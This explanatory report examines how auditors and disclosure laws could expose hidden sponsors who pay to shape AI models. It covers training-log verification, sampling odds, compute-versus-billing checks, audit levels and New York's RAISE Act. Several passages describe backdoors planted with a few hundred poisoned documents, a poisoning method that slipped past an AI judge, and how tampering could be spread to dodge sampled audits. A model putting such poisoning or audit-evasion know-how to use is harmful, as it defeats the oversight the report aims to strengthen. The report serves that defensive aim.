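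To find a sponsor, an auditor has to connect the technical records, which mostly name people inside the firm, with the contracts and payment records, which name outsiders. If an engineer added 5,000 summaries of a minister's speeches to the training data in the same week that a consultancy first paid the firm, the consultancy may have ordered the summaries. The dates don't prove this, but they give the auditor a reason to interview the engineer and the consultancy.

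### Records that are hard to rewrite

Audits usually come months after training, which gives a dishonest developer time to alter the records. Hashes make this harder. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer can't replace a file undetected if somebody else already holds its hash.

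A developer can commit to a list of training data by handing over its hash before showing the list itself. For example, the developer can hand over the hash in January, keep the list secret, and show it to an auditor in June. If the June list has the same hash, it's the same list.

In a log that grows every day, the developer can copy the hash of each entry into the next one. If anyone later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. A developer that controls the whole log can still recompute every later hash, so it also has to deposit the latest hash regularly with somebody it doesn't control, such as an auditor or a regulator.

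The same method works for contracts. If OpenAI and the Pentagon had deposited a hash of their signed agreement, it would be much easier to settle which version was final, and the deposit wouldn't have revealed any of the terms.

But a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the file since the deposit. If the engineer logged the flattering summaries as "style corrections", the hash will still match even though that description is false.

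### Re-running the training

An auditor can check whether a training log is true by repeating some of the training. Training happens in many steps, each of which uses a batch of data to adjust the model's weights slightly. Anyone who repeats a step with the same starting weights, batch and code should get nearly the same new weights.

In 2021 Jia and colleagues turned this into a scheme called proof-of-learning, in which the developer hands over a series of saved weights and the data used to train each into the next. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers using the scheme to check that a developer trained only on data from a public trust. It notes that a developer might fake a series that passes the check, and that commercial concerns may make honest developers reluctant to share their weights.

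Yonadav Shavit proposed a more confidential version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer saves its code, the order of its data and periodic snapshots of the weights. A verifier then chooses segments of the training run to repeat in a computing cluster that has no permanent storage and can't communicate with the outside world. The verifier learns whether the segments match the log without seeing the data or the weights.

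A few months later, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks. In the first, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, so that it can't search afterwards for a seed that makes a false log look right. The second relies on a model's tendency to predict data unusually well for a short time after training on it. If a snapshot doesn't show this effect for the batch supposedly just used, the log is probably false. The checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

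They have trouble with added data, however. A model that has learned from everything on the declared list may also have learned from something else, and a hidden sponsor would probably want to add material. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the 2023 method can't reliably detect such additions. Their own system keeps a record of every step:

1. Before a step, the system computes fingerprints of the weights, of the batch of data and of the optimiser's state (running figures that help determine how far to adjust each weight).
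2. After the step, it computes fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
3. It signs the entry and links it to the previous one by a hash. Each step must start from the fingerprints with which the last one ended, so the developer can't slip an extra step in between.
4. It selects about 1% of the steps at random and runs them again, to check that the declared data and code lead to the recorded result.

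Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With the largest model, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. When they replaced, added or removed data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the system almost always detected the change. They also tried to alter a trained model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, and the system detected every meaningful change.

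Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, though. The system also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify it. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose of letting researchers prove that they trained on the data they declared. It is much riskier if the developer's secret client is an intelligence service.

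The record is also harder to keep for large models. Banerjee and Aarne warn that saving the full state of a model after each step would probably cause major storage problems. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, so 100,000 steps would need 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone. The SHA-256 hashes of all those snapshots would fit into 3.2 megabytes. A developer can therefore keep a hash for every step and a full snapshot for every thousandth, and an auditor can recompute the steps in between and check them against the hashes. This works only if repeating a step gives exactly the same result. In ordinary training it often doesn't, because chips may round numbers differently the second time.

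A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about a secret file is true without showing the file, and the auditor doesn't have to repeat the computation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the committed files, such as a count of the training documents that mention a certain minister.

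Such proofs are usually too slow for large models. According to Liu and Sharma, a 2025 system needed just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would take about a day per update. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a kind of proof that takes less computation and certifies only that a committed model achieves a claimed score on text the auditor selects. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses this approach for language models. The computation needed doesn't depend on how many steps the training took, but the proof doesn't show how the developer made the model, so the ministry's summariser could pass.

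### How many segments to check

Re-running all of the training would take about as much computation as the original, so auditors have to sample. If a fraction f of the segments in a log is false and the auditor re-runs n segments chosen at random, each one has probability 1 − f of not being false, and the probability that none of them is false is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

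| False segments | Segments re-run | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

Sampling is good at exposing a developer that has faked much of its log but poor at finding one brief intervention. If a log has 10,000 segments and one is false, the auditor has to re-run 9,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. The formula does not apply in this case because it assumes that the log has many more segments than the auditor checks.

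A developer may be able to plant a backdoor by tampering with very little of a training run. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents, averaging about 1,150 tokens, put a backdoor into models with up to 13 billion weights. Together the documents contain fewer than 300,000 tokens, so they could fit into a single step of a large training run, which often processes several million. If the developer spread them over 250 steps, an audit that repeats 1% of steps would have a 92% chance of repeating at least one of those steps, compared with 1% if they were all in one step. The tests in *Training Witnesses* spread the tampering evenly, which makes it easier to detect. Putting all the documents into one step might make the backdoor less effective, so the developer may have to give up some effectiveness to lower the chance of detection.

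An auditor can also target particular segments. Fine-tuning comes last and is usually much shorter than pretraining, so an auditor may be able to re-run all of it and sample only from the rest of training. Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning may succeed more often at this stage than during pretraining. Poisoning fine-tuning generally requires insider access, which a sponsor who works through the developer already has.

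Even a perfect re-run shows only that the developer used the data it declared, so somebody still has to recognise what is wrong with it. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when the researchers told it exactly how the poisoning worked. The narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger studied were easier to find by inspecting the training data than by questioning the model, but a sponsor with good engineers might use something closer to Phantom Transfer.

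### Approvals that bind executives

A developer can also make it harder for one person to change a model. Banerjee and Aarne propose requiring several people to approve each model release and any change to the training data or the programs that filter it. For each release, the log should state who approved it, what tests they ran and how they intend the model to behave. Storage that nobody can overwrite would keep the data and logs safe, and regular hash checks would show whether the model in use is the one the company approved.

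They also want the record to include every filter and edit the developer applies to the data, and the data's source, including the name of the model that wrote any AI-generated text. A model can pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait, if both derive from the same base model. A reader would see nothing odd in the text but could learn from the log that it came from a model somebody had tampered with.

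Requiring several approvals helps most when the approvers are independent. If one engineer in ten would do a sponsor a favour, a sponsor who needs approval from two engineers on unconnected teams succeeds about one time in a hundred. If both engineers report to the same vice president, and the vice president is doing the favour, the second approval adds little protection.

The main weakness of internal safeguards is that senior leaders can get around them. Banerjee and Aarne observe that these leaders often have the authority to override security controls, and can present unusual access as a business need or influence the review. To bind executives, a rule would have to deny them access to the weights unless someone outside their chain of command agrees, and require a record of every override to be sent to the board or an outside auditor. The company could still do what its chief executive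 wants, but there would be a record that he couldn't delete.

These measures slow engineers down, and Banerjee and Aarne think this discourages companies from adopting them. They also suggest dividing the work on data filters among separate teams, so that few insiders understand the whole system. They acknowledge that this concentrates power in those few, who would be the people a sponsor most wants to recruit.

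### Compute used and compute paid for

Verified training logs don't contain the name of whoever paid. An auditor can look for it by comparing the logs with the bills. Suppose the firm behind the summariser rents chips at $2.50 an hour, and its records for one quarter look like this:

| Project | Chip-hours in the training logs | Chip-hours on invoices the firm paid |
|---|---|---|
| Model for a bank | 25,000 | 25,000 |
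| Model for a publisher | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Tests and failed runs | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| News summariser | 12,000 | 0 |
| Total | 60,000 | 48,000 |

The logs show 12,000 hours of computing time, worth $30,000, that the firm didn't pay for. The cloud provider's records might show that a consultancy paid for them. This needn't be suspicious, since cloud providers give start-ups free computing time and some clients prefer to use their own cloud accounts. But the auditor would then know to ask about the consultancy, which neither the training log nor the firm's bank statements named.

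If the firm had instead paid for 60,000 hours and logged only 48,000, it might have rented chips it didn't need or trained a model it hasn't shown the auditor.

This comparison works much better for finding hidden projects than for finding small hidden changes. Suppose the firm took an existing model with 32 billion weights and fine-tuned it on 20,000 flattering summaries of 500 tokens each. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the job needs about 1.9 × 10^18 operations. An H100 chip running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed could do that in under an hour and a half. At $2.50 an hour, training in the loyalty would cost less than $4, a gap no accountant would notice. Auditors would have to find the change in the data or the approvals.

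A careful sponsor can also keep the money out of the firm's books. The ministry could pay the founder's brother for advice, or promise the founder a contract next year. Side agreements can be verbal, like OpenAI's promise not to train on Epoch AI's mathematics problems. If the ministry pays through the consultancy, the invoice can be accurate and still name only the consultancy. Similarly, FTX's stake in Anthropic was on record, but the use of its customers' money to help pay for it was not.

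Auditors can ask the cloud provider to confirm the bills directly, so that the firm can't supply altered copies. They can also ask executives to sign a statement that they've disclosed every agreement about the model, so that a court can punish them if the statement is false. An unpaid project is also odd, and a small firm that uses 12,000 chip-hours on a summariser for which it has no customer ought to be able to explain why. These checks help little if the founder has a plausible story and the payment went to a foreign account.

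### Outside auditors

Somebody has to do this work, and the fullest proposal for it is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor may see and how far the auditor has to trust the company:

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities, obvious gaps in safety documents | Any deliberate concealment |
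| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Careless safety practices, selective reporting of tests | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed runs | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

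Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A level 2 auditor would see samples of training logs, parts of the training data, records of who used how much computing power, and records of important decisions. That's enough to begin the comparison with the bills, but the listed access doesn't include contracts with clients or investors. A level 3 auditor could examine any process or decision, which presumably covers contracts too.

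The audits they recommend for now would probably miss a sponsor who wanted to stay hidden. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. Both levels depend on compute accounting, the systematic tracking of computing power to check that the company used it as described. They consider this technically difficult, and a company that owns its data centres may have no cloud bills to compare with the logs.

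These audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. Finding sponsors isn't their main purpose, and a loyalty built into an AI system on a client's orders, with management's approval, doesn't clearly belong to any of the four categories.

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require audits of some AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the job. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for further violations.

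The Illinois audit covers how a developer manages catastrophic risks. A different section of the Act requires developers to list their larger owners, and the auditor doesn't have to check that list. The audit does cover the developer's duty to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders as well as outsiders, so an auditor could reasonably ask for approval logs and access lists. But if the chief executive approved a change to please a sponsor, the developer could say it was authorised.

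California nearly required audits too. Legislators removed an audit requirement starting in 2030 from SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a State Assembly committee. In September 2026 the state passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The governor then ordered a study of whether to station auditors inside frontier companies. On-site auditors would help in a search for hidden sponsors because they can watch approvals as they happen and don't have to depend on files prepared for a visit.

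OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal for mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* discusses a common doubt about such plans, which is that AI systems change faster than the methods for evaluating them. This doubt applies more to tests of a model's abilities than to a search for its sponsor, because contracts and bank statements look much the same as they did ten years ago.

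### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income may not want to ask it awkward questions. The Illinois General Assembly barred auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and from linking payment to the results. But the developer still selects and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. Under California's new rules, a person who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before working on that audit.

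Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor needs at least ten clients to keep each one at or below 10%, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors should also take other work. At their level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. A state could use similar fees to pay auditors and could assign them itself.

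None of these rules covers conflicts of interest involving hidden sponsors, because an audit firm can declare ties only to parties it knows are involved. If the consultancy that paid for the summariser's chips is also one of the audit firm's best clients, the auditors may not realise they have a conflict until they've nearly finished the audit.

### Trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Training data, code and weights are valuable, and an auditor with several clients could leak one company's methods to another, even by accident. The Illinois law lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require them to work on the premises. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to outsiders during merger negotiations, using closed data rooms and teams whose members take no part in competing decisions. OpenMined, which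 develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

The objection that audits could expose trade secrets is stronger for technical records than for financial ones. An auditor who learns that a consultancy paid $30,000 for chips doesn't learn how the model works. Clients' names can also be sensitive, but the auditor could check them in confidence and publicly report only whether every large payment came from a party the developer had disclosed.

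Restrictions on notes and copies could still prevent auditors from comparing compute use with payments. Nobody can match thousands of lines of usage logs against invoices from memory, so the developer would have to provide an on-site computer for the comparison. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. An auditor who wasn't allowed to see the client contracts would have to report that nobody had verified who ordered the work.

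## What disclosure laws require, and whom they miss

An outside auditor usually sees a developer's contracts only if the developer cooperates. Disclosure laws instead require the developer to publish certain facts or send them to a regulator. Most AI disclosure laws cover how a model works and what risks it poses. New York's will also require the largest AI developers to tell a state office who owns them, starting on 1 January 2027.

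### New York's list of owners

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list every person or entity that beneficially owns 5% or more of it, and persons who did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially.

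FTX's companies held just under 8% of Anthropic until 2024. Under the five-year rule, Anthropic would have to list them as former owners if it is still privately held when it files. Most of the other investors whose stakes have become public, such as Eric Schmidt and David Su, held far too little to be listed.

Federal securities law narrows the loophole created by the higher threshold for public companies, because it already requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it publicly. The wording is a bigger problem for subsidiaries. Google isn't listed but its parent, Alphabet, is, so Google seems to fit the descriptions of both a private and a public company. This hardly matters when the parent owns the whole subsidiary. But if a listed company owned 60% of a developer and a little-known fund owned 10%, the developer would have to name the fund under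 the 5% rule but could leave it out under the 50% rule. The securities law wouldn't require the fund to report its stake, because its shares are in the unlisted subsidiary.

It's also unclear whether the public will see any owners' names. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed statements, without their contact details. The law's wording better supports publishing only this list, because it describes a list of developers and not their statements. But since the law withholds only the contact details, one could argue that the office may publish the rest of each statement.

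A journalist could still request the statements under the state's freedom of information law. The RAISE Act exempts reports on safety incidents and on the risks of internal use from that law, as the bill text from the New York State Senate shows, but section 1428 contains no such exemption. The office could still refuse under the general exceptions for personal privacy and trade secrets.

A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers. The attorney general may be able to ask for more. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations that can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. These maximums were once ten times as high,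 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

All of these penalties apply to the developer. If a fund manager lies to the developer about who is behind the fund, the developer files a false statement in good faith, and section 1428 contains no penalty for the manager. The developer also has little reason to check who is behind the fund, since it can't correct a statement it doesn't know is false.

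The state has started to prepare. DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register, and reports that a state spokesperson wouldn't detail how the state would act against companies that don't register.

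### Which developers have to file

Section 1428 covers only what the Act calls large frontier developers. To qualify, a company must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The model must also be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

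Because investment doesn't count as revenue, a startup could raise $3 billion from undisclosed investors, spend it on a training run of 10^26 operations and sell nothing, without having to list any of its owners. Such a startup depends entirely on its investors, so they may well have more influence over it than shareholders have over a company with millions of customers.

The affiliate rule closes part of this gap. Affiliates include anyone who controls the developer, directly or through intermediaries. If the startup's secret controller also owns a shipping company with $600 million in revenue, that revenue counts and the startup has to file. But the state can't count the shipping company's revenue unless it already knows who controls the startup, which is what the filing is supposed to reveal.

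The computing threshold leaves out nearly everyone who adapts an existing model. Fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations, but the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The software firm that tuned a 32-billion-weight model to flatter a ministry used about one 50-millionth of that amount.

The Act doesn't cover governments either, because it defines a developer as a "person" and the only organisations it counts as persons are nongovernmental. A state laboratory that trains its own model therefore doesn't have to file a statement. If the state hires a private contractor to train the model, the contractor must file, but its statement lists the contractor's owners and needn't mention the client.

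### How to count an indirect stake

Suppose a sponsor holds 60% of a fund that owns 8% of a privately held developer. Whether the sponsor must be listed depends on how its stake is counted. Multiplying the two shares gives 4.8% (0.60 × 0.08), and the sponsor stays off the list. Counting by control gives 8%, because whoever controls the fund decides how it votes all its shares, and the sponsor must be listed.

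Section 1428 doesn't define "beneficially own." A court might borrow the definition from federal securities law, which also uses a 5% threshold. Under that definition, a beneficial owner is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares. If the sponsor can direct the fund's manager, the sponsor beneficially owns 8%. In many investment funds, however, the manager alone decides how to vote the shares and whether to sell them. In that case the manager beneficially owns the 8% and the sponsor beneficially owns none of it, even if the sponsor put up 99% of the money.

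This result makes sense if the law is meant to identify who can influence a developer through its shares. If it is meant to identify who pays, multiplying the stakes along each chain of companies is better, and the threshold should probably be lower. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, combines the methods. It multiplies the stakes but also counts people who control a company in the chain. Its threshold is usually 25%, so it would miss this developer's sponsor either way.

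The fund owns 8% directly, and New York's list includes "persons or entities", so the developer has to name the fund on any reading. It may not have to name anyone behind the fund. Under the FATF's definition, a beneficial owner is always a human being, but nothing in section 1428 clearly requires the developer to look behind the fund. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Department of Financial Services can require additional information in the statements. The department could settle the question by stating on the form how to count ownership and asking who is behind each fund.

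A better definition wouldn't help identify a sponsor who splits the stake. Say the sponsor controls two funds and holds 60% of each, and each fund owns 4.9% of the developer. The sponsor's stake is 5.9% if you multiply the percentages and 9.8% if you count the funds' shares in full, so the sponsor belongs on the list under both methods. But neither fund reaches 5%, so the developer sees two small investors and has no particular reason to ask who owns them. Dividing the shares among friends has a similar effect. The Act treats a group of persons acting in concert as one person, but the developer would have to know that they are doing so.

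### California and the European Union

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. According to Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two laws, they require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, but SB 53 does not require an ownership filing.

The transparency report at least ties a model to a company. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, the developer has to publish a page on its website with the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. If the model is large enough, this seems to rule out an anonymous launch like Hunter Alpha's. But under New York's text, giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as "deploying" it. A company that puts an unnamed model on Chatbot Arena to see how users rate it could reasonably claim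 this exception.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines responsibility more broadly. Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark. If a ministry orders a news summariser and releases it under its own name, the ministry is the provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code.

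That prevents a sponsor from leaving its legal duties to a contractor, but it does little to expose a hidden sponsor. A ministry that wants to stay hidden can let the software firm sell the summariser under the firm's name. The firm is then the provider, and the Act doesn't require it to disclose who paid.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. The documentation covers the model's design, its training data and the computing power used. An investigator with access to it could compare the computing power with the bills, but would have to get the bills from somebody else. Openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

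| | New York | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 5% list, or 50% for public companies | Not required | Not required |
| Who paid for the training | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Clients | Not required | Not required | Only a client that is itself the provider |
| Documentation | Public safety framework and a report at release | The same | Technical file for regulators, public summary of training data |
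| Military exemption | Government bodies aren't covered; "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity | "Catastrophic risk" excludes lawful federal activity | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Research exemption | Academic research at accredited New York colleges, and the Empire AI consortium | None for universities | Models made only for scientific research, and most work before release |
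| Internal use | Owner list still applies; no public report without a release | No public report without a release | General-purpose model duties mostly don't apply to purely internal use |

The American laws are stricter than the European one about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers in New York must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* gives the current deadline as 30 days after the end of each quarter. The summaries are confidential and cover dangers such as a model evading its developer's control. A loyalty that the developer built in deliberately might not appear in them, since the developer would not regard the model as out of control.

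New York's law lets developers black out passages in their published frameworks and reports to protect trade secrets or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This permission covers only published documents, so it doesn't let developers leave an owner out of the statement they send to the state.

### Registers of company owners

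When an AI law requires only the name of a fund, a general register of company owners might identify the people behind it. The United States briefly tried to build such a register. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies were to report to the Treasury anyone who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. The Treasury expected about 32 million companies to file.

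In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners to the federal ownership register. Companies like J5 LLC in Nevada and Tombstone Resources in Wyoming now report nothing to it. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. A foreign sponsor can avoid reporting by setting up a company in Delaware. Even before the exemption, the register was closed to the public and left out many large companies and investment funds, so it would have been more useful to police than to reporters.

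New York's register has shrunk in the same way, because the state law uses the federal law's definitions. Cogency Global's *New York’s LLC Transparency Act Part II* explains that the law took effect on 1 January 2026, shortly after the state clarified that it covers only limited liability companies formed in a foreign country and registered to do business in New York. The state's database of reports isn't public. A Delaware shell company therefore won't have to tell New York who owns it, although OpenAI will have to name its larger owners.

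The EU has moved towards a compromise on who may see registers of company owners. A 2018 directive opened them to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy, and several countries closed their registers. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, researchers and civil society groups that work on money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to write this into national law.

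European registers usually have a 25% ownership threshold, which is too high to show who holds 8% of an AI developer. They can still help if the fund in the earlier example is a Luxembourg company. The sponsor's 60% stake in the fund exceeds the threshold, so Luxembourg's register should name the sponsor. An official could then find the fund on New York's list and the sponsor in Luxembourg's register. A journalist could do the same only if New York releases the fund's name. If the fund is in Delaware, neither could trace it to the sponsor this way.

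### Five sponsors

The gaps are easier to see with particular sponsors. Imagine five who each support a privately held developer that has to file in New York:

- A businesswoman owns 2% of it through a shell company.
- A credit fund has lent it $2 billion, secured on its chips.
- One customer provides 70% of its revenue.
- A foreign state owns 12% through an investment company.
- A client has paid for a model that only the client will use.

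California's law would name none of them. The table shows who would have to appear under the other rules.

| Sponsor | New York's owner list | EU AI Act | Company registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder with 2% | No | No | No |
| Lender | No, unless the loan counts as ownership | No | Only if the loan terms amount to control |
| Large customer | No | Only if it markets the system as its own | No |
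| Foreign state with 12% | Its investment company, perhaps the state too | No | Not for a 12% stake |
| Client of an unreleased system | No | Only if it puts the system into service in the EU under its own name | No |

Missing the businesswoman probably does little harm, because a 2% stake rarely gives its holder much influence. Missing the lender could matter more. Many AI companies borrow through notes that later turn into shares, and under securities law a right to acquire shares normally counts as ownership only if the holder can use it within 60 days. A lender whose notes convert next year could therefore have a larger claim on the company than anyone on the list and still not appear on it. Loan contracts can also restrict how the borrower spends its money, which gives the lender some influence before it owns any shares.

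Of the five sponsors, only the foreign state clearly leaves a trace in New York. The developer must name the investment company, but it is unclear whether it must also name the state. The list covers "persons or entities", and a government isn't a "person" under the Act, though it might be an entity. For former owners, the list covers only persons, so a state that had held its 12% directly and sold it last year could argue that it need not be listed.

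The client has the most direct influence on how the model behaves and is the easiest to leave out. Section 1428 requires companies that develop a frontier model to file, whether or not they release it, but the developer names only its own owners. If the client uses the system in Europe under its own name, the AI Act may treat it as the provider, which makes it legally responsible but doesn't necessarily make its name public. Only providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to enter their names in an EU database, and some police and border systems go into a part closed to the public. If the client is an army and uses the system only for defence, the Act doesn't apply.

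New York could close part of the gap without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the state office can adopt "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could require developers to name anyone who supplied more than, say, 10% of the money for training a model, and anyone with a contractual right to decide how the model behaves. This would cover the client, as well as the lender and the customer if their money paid for the training. It would still miss a sponsor who secretly pays an engineer. A developer might also challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the legislature chose to ask about owners and could have asked about clients.

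### Privacy, cost and security

People who own shares in a controversial company may receive threats, and the European court struck down a law to protect owners' privacy. But New York's list covers very few people. At most 20 owners can each hold 5% of a company, though counting by control may add a few more because several people can share control of one stake. At a valuation of $10 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $500 million. Someone who owns that much of an AI company has a weaker claim to anonymity than the owner of a small family business.

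The state could also keep the names confidential, which would protect the owners' privacy almost completely. But outsiders, who often notice what officials miss, would not see the names. A former business partner who sees a nominee's name on a public list may know at once whose money it is. The EU preserves some of this benefit by giving journalists and researchers access, and New York could do the same.

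Companies also object to the cost and to vague duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature responded by copying much of California's wording, but it left "beneficially own" undefined, so the complaint is still fair on ownership.

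The costs are modest. New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, and large developers have to cover the running costs. If ten companies shared that sum equally, each would pay about $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of them. Listing direct shareholders costs almost nothing because every company has a record of them. Tracing the people behind each fund costs more, and fund managers may have promised their investors confidentiality. A developer can avoid most of that work by selling shares only to funds that agree to disclose their investors, though a startup that badly needs money may not feel able to insist.

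The strength of the security objection depends on what the state collects. An enemy would learn little about what a model can do from a list of shareholders, but a list of clients could reveal which developer works for an intelligence agency. A database that holds both for every large developer would also be an obvious target for hackers. The state could exempt classified contracts from its form and leave them to inspectors with security clearances.

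Regulators already have some systems suitable for the remaining records. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential AI safety reports. States could share ownership statements the same way, although each state that receives them is another place they can leak from.

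Congress may also limit what states can require. The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill on outside reviews of AI developers, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November 2026 letting stricter state laws stand. Ownership isn't obviously part of any of these areas, so New York's list might survive either version. But a developer that didn't want to file could argue that the list is a form of risk transparency.

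## Whether a large AI project can stay secret

A sponsor who doesn't want to appear on any disclosure form might try to hide the whole project. Researchers who study possible AI treaties have looked at how well this would work, because a country that agreed to limit its own AI would want to know if another was cheating. They mostly ask whether somebody could hide the computing power. Their work helps to find hidden sponsors only up to a point, because people can know about a data centre without knowing who pays for the models trained there.

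### Satellite images and power

Outsiders can now measure a large site quite well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers, cost $6.4 billion and has as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI worked mainly from satellite images, company disclosures and what it knew about the chips. It judged that a building was running when the moving fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in the images. It also looked for water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside.

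But Huawei hadn't hidden the campus, whose construction began with an official ceremony in 2023. The estimate is therefore a poor test of whether anyone would find a site its owner wanted to hide.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how detection gets harder as sites shrink:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
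| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the computers fit in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

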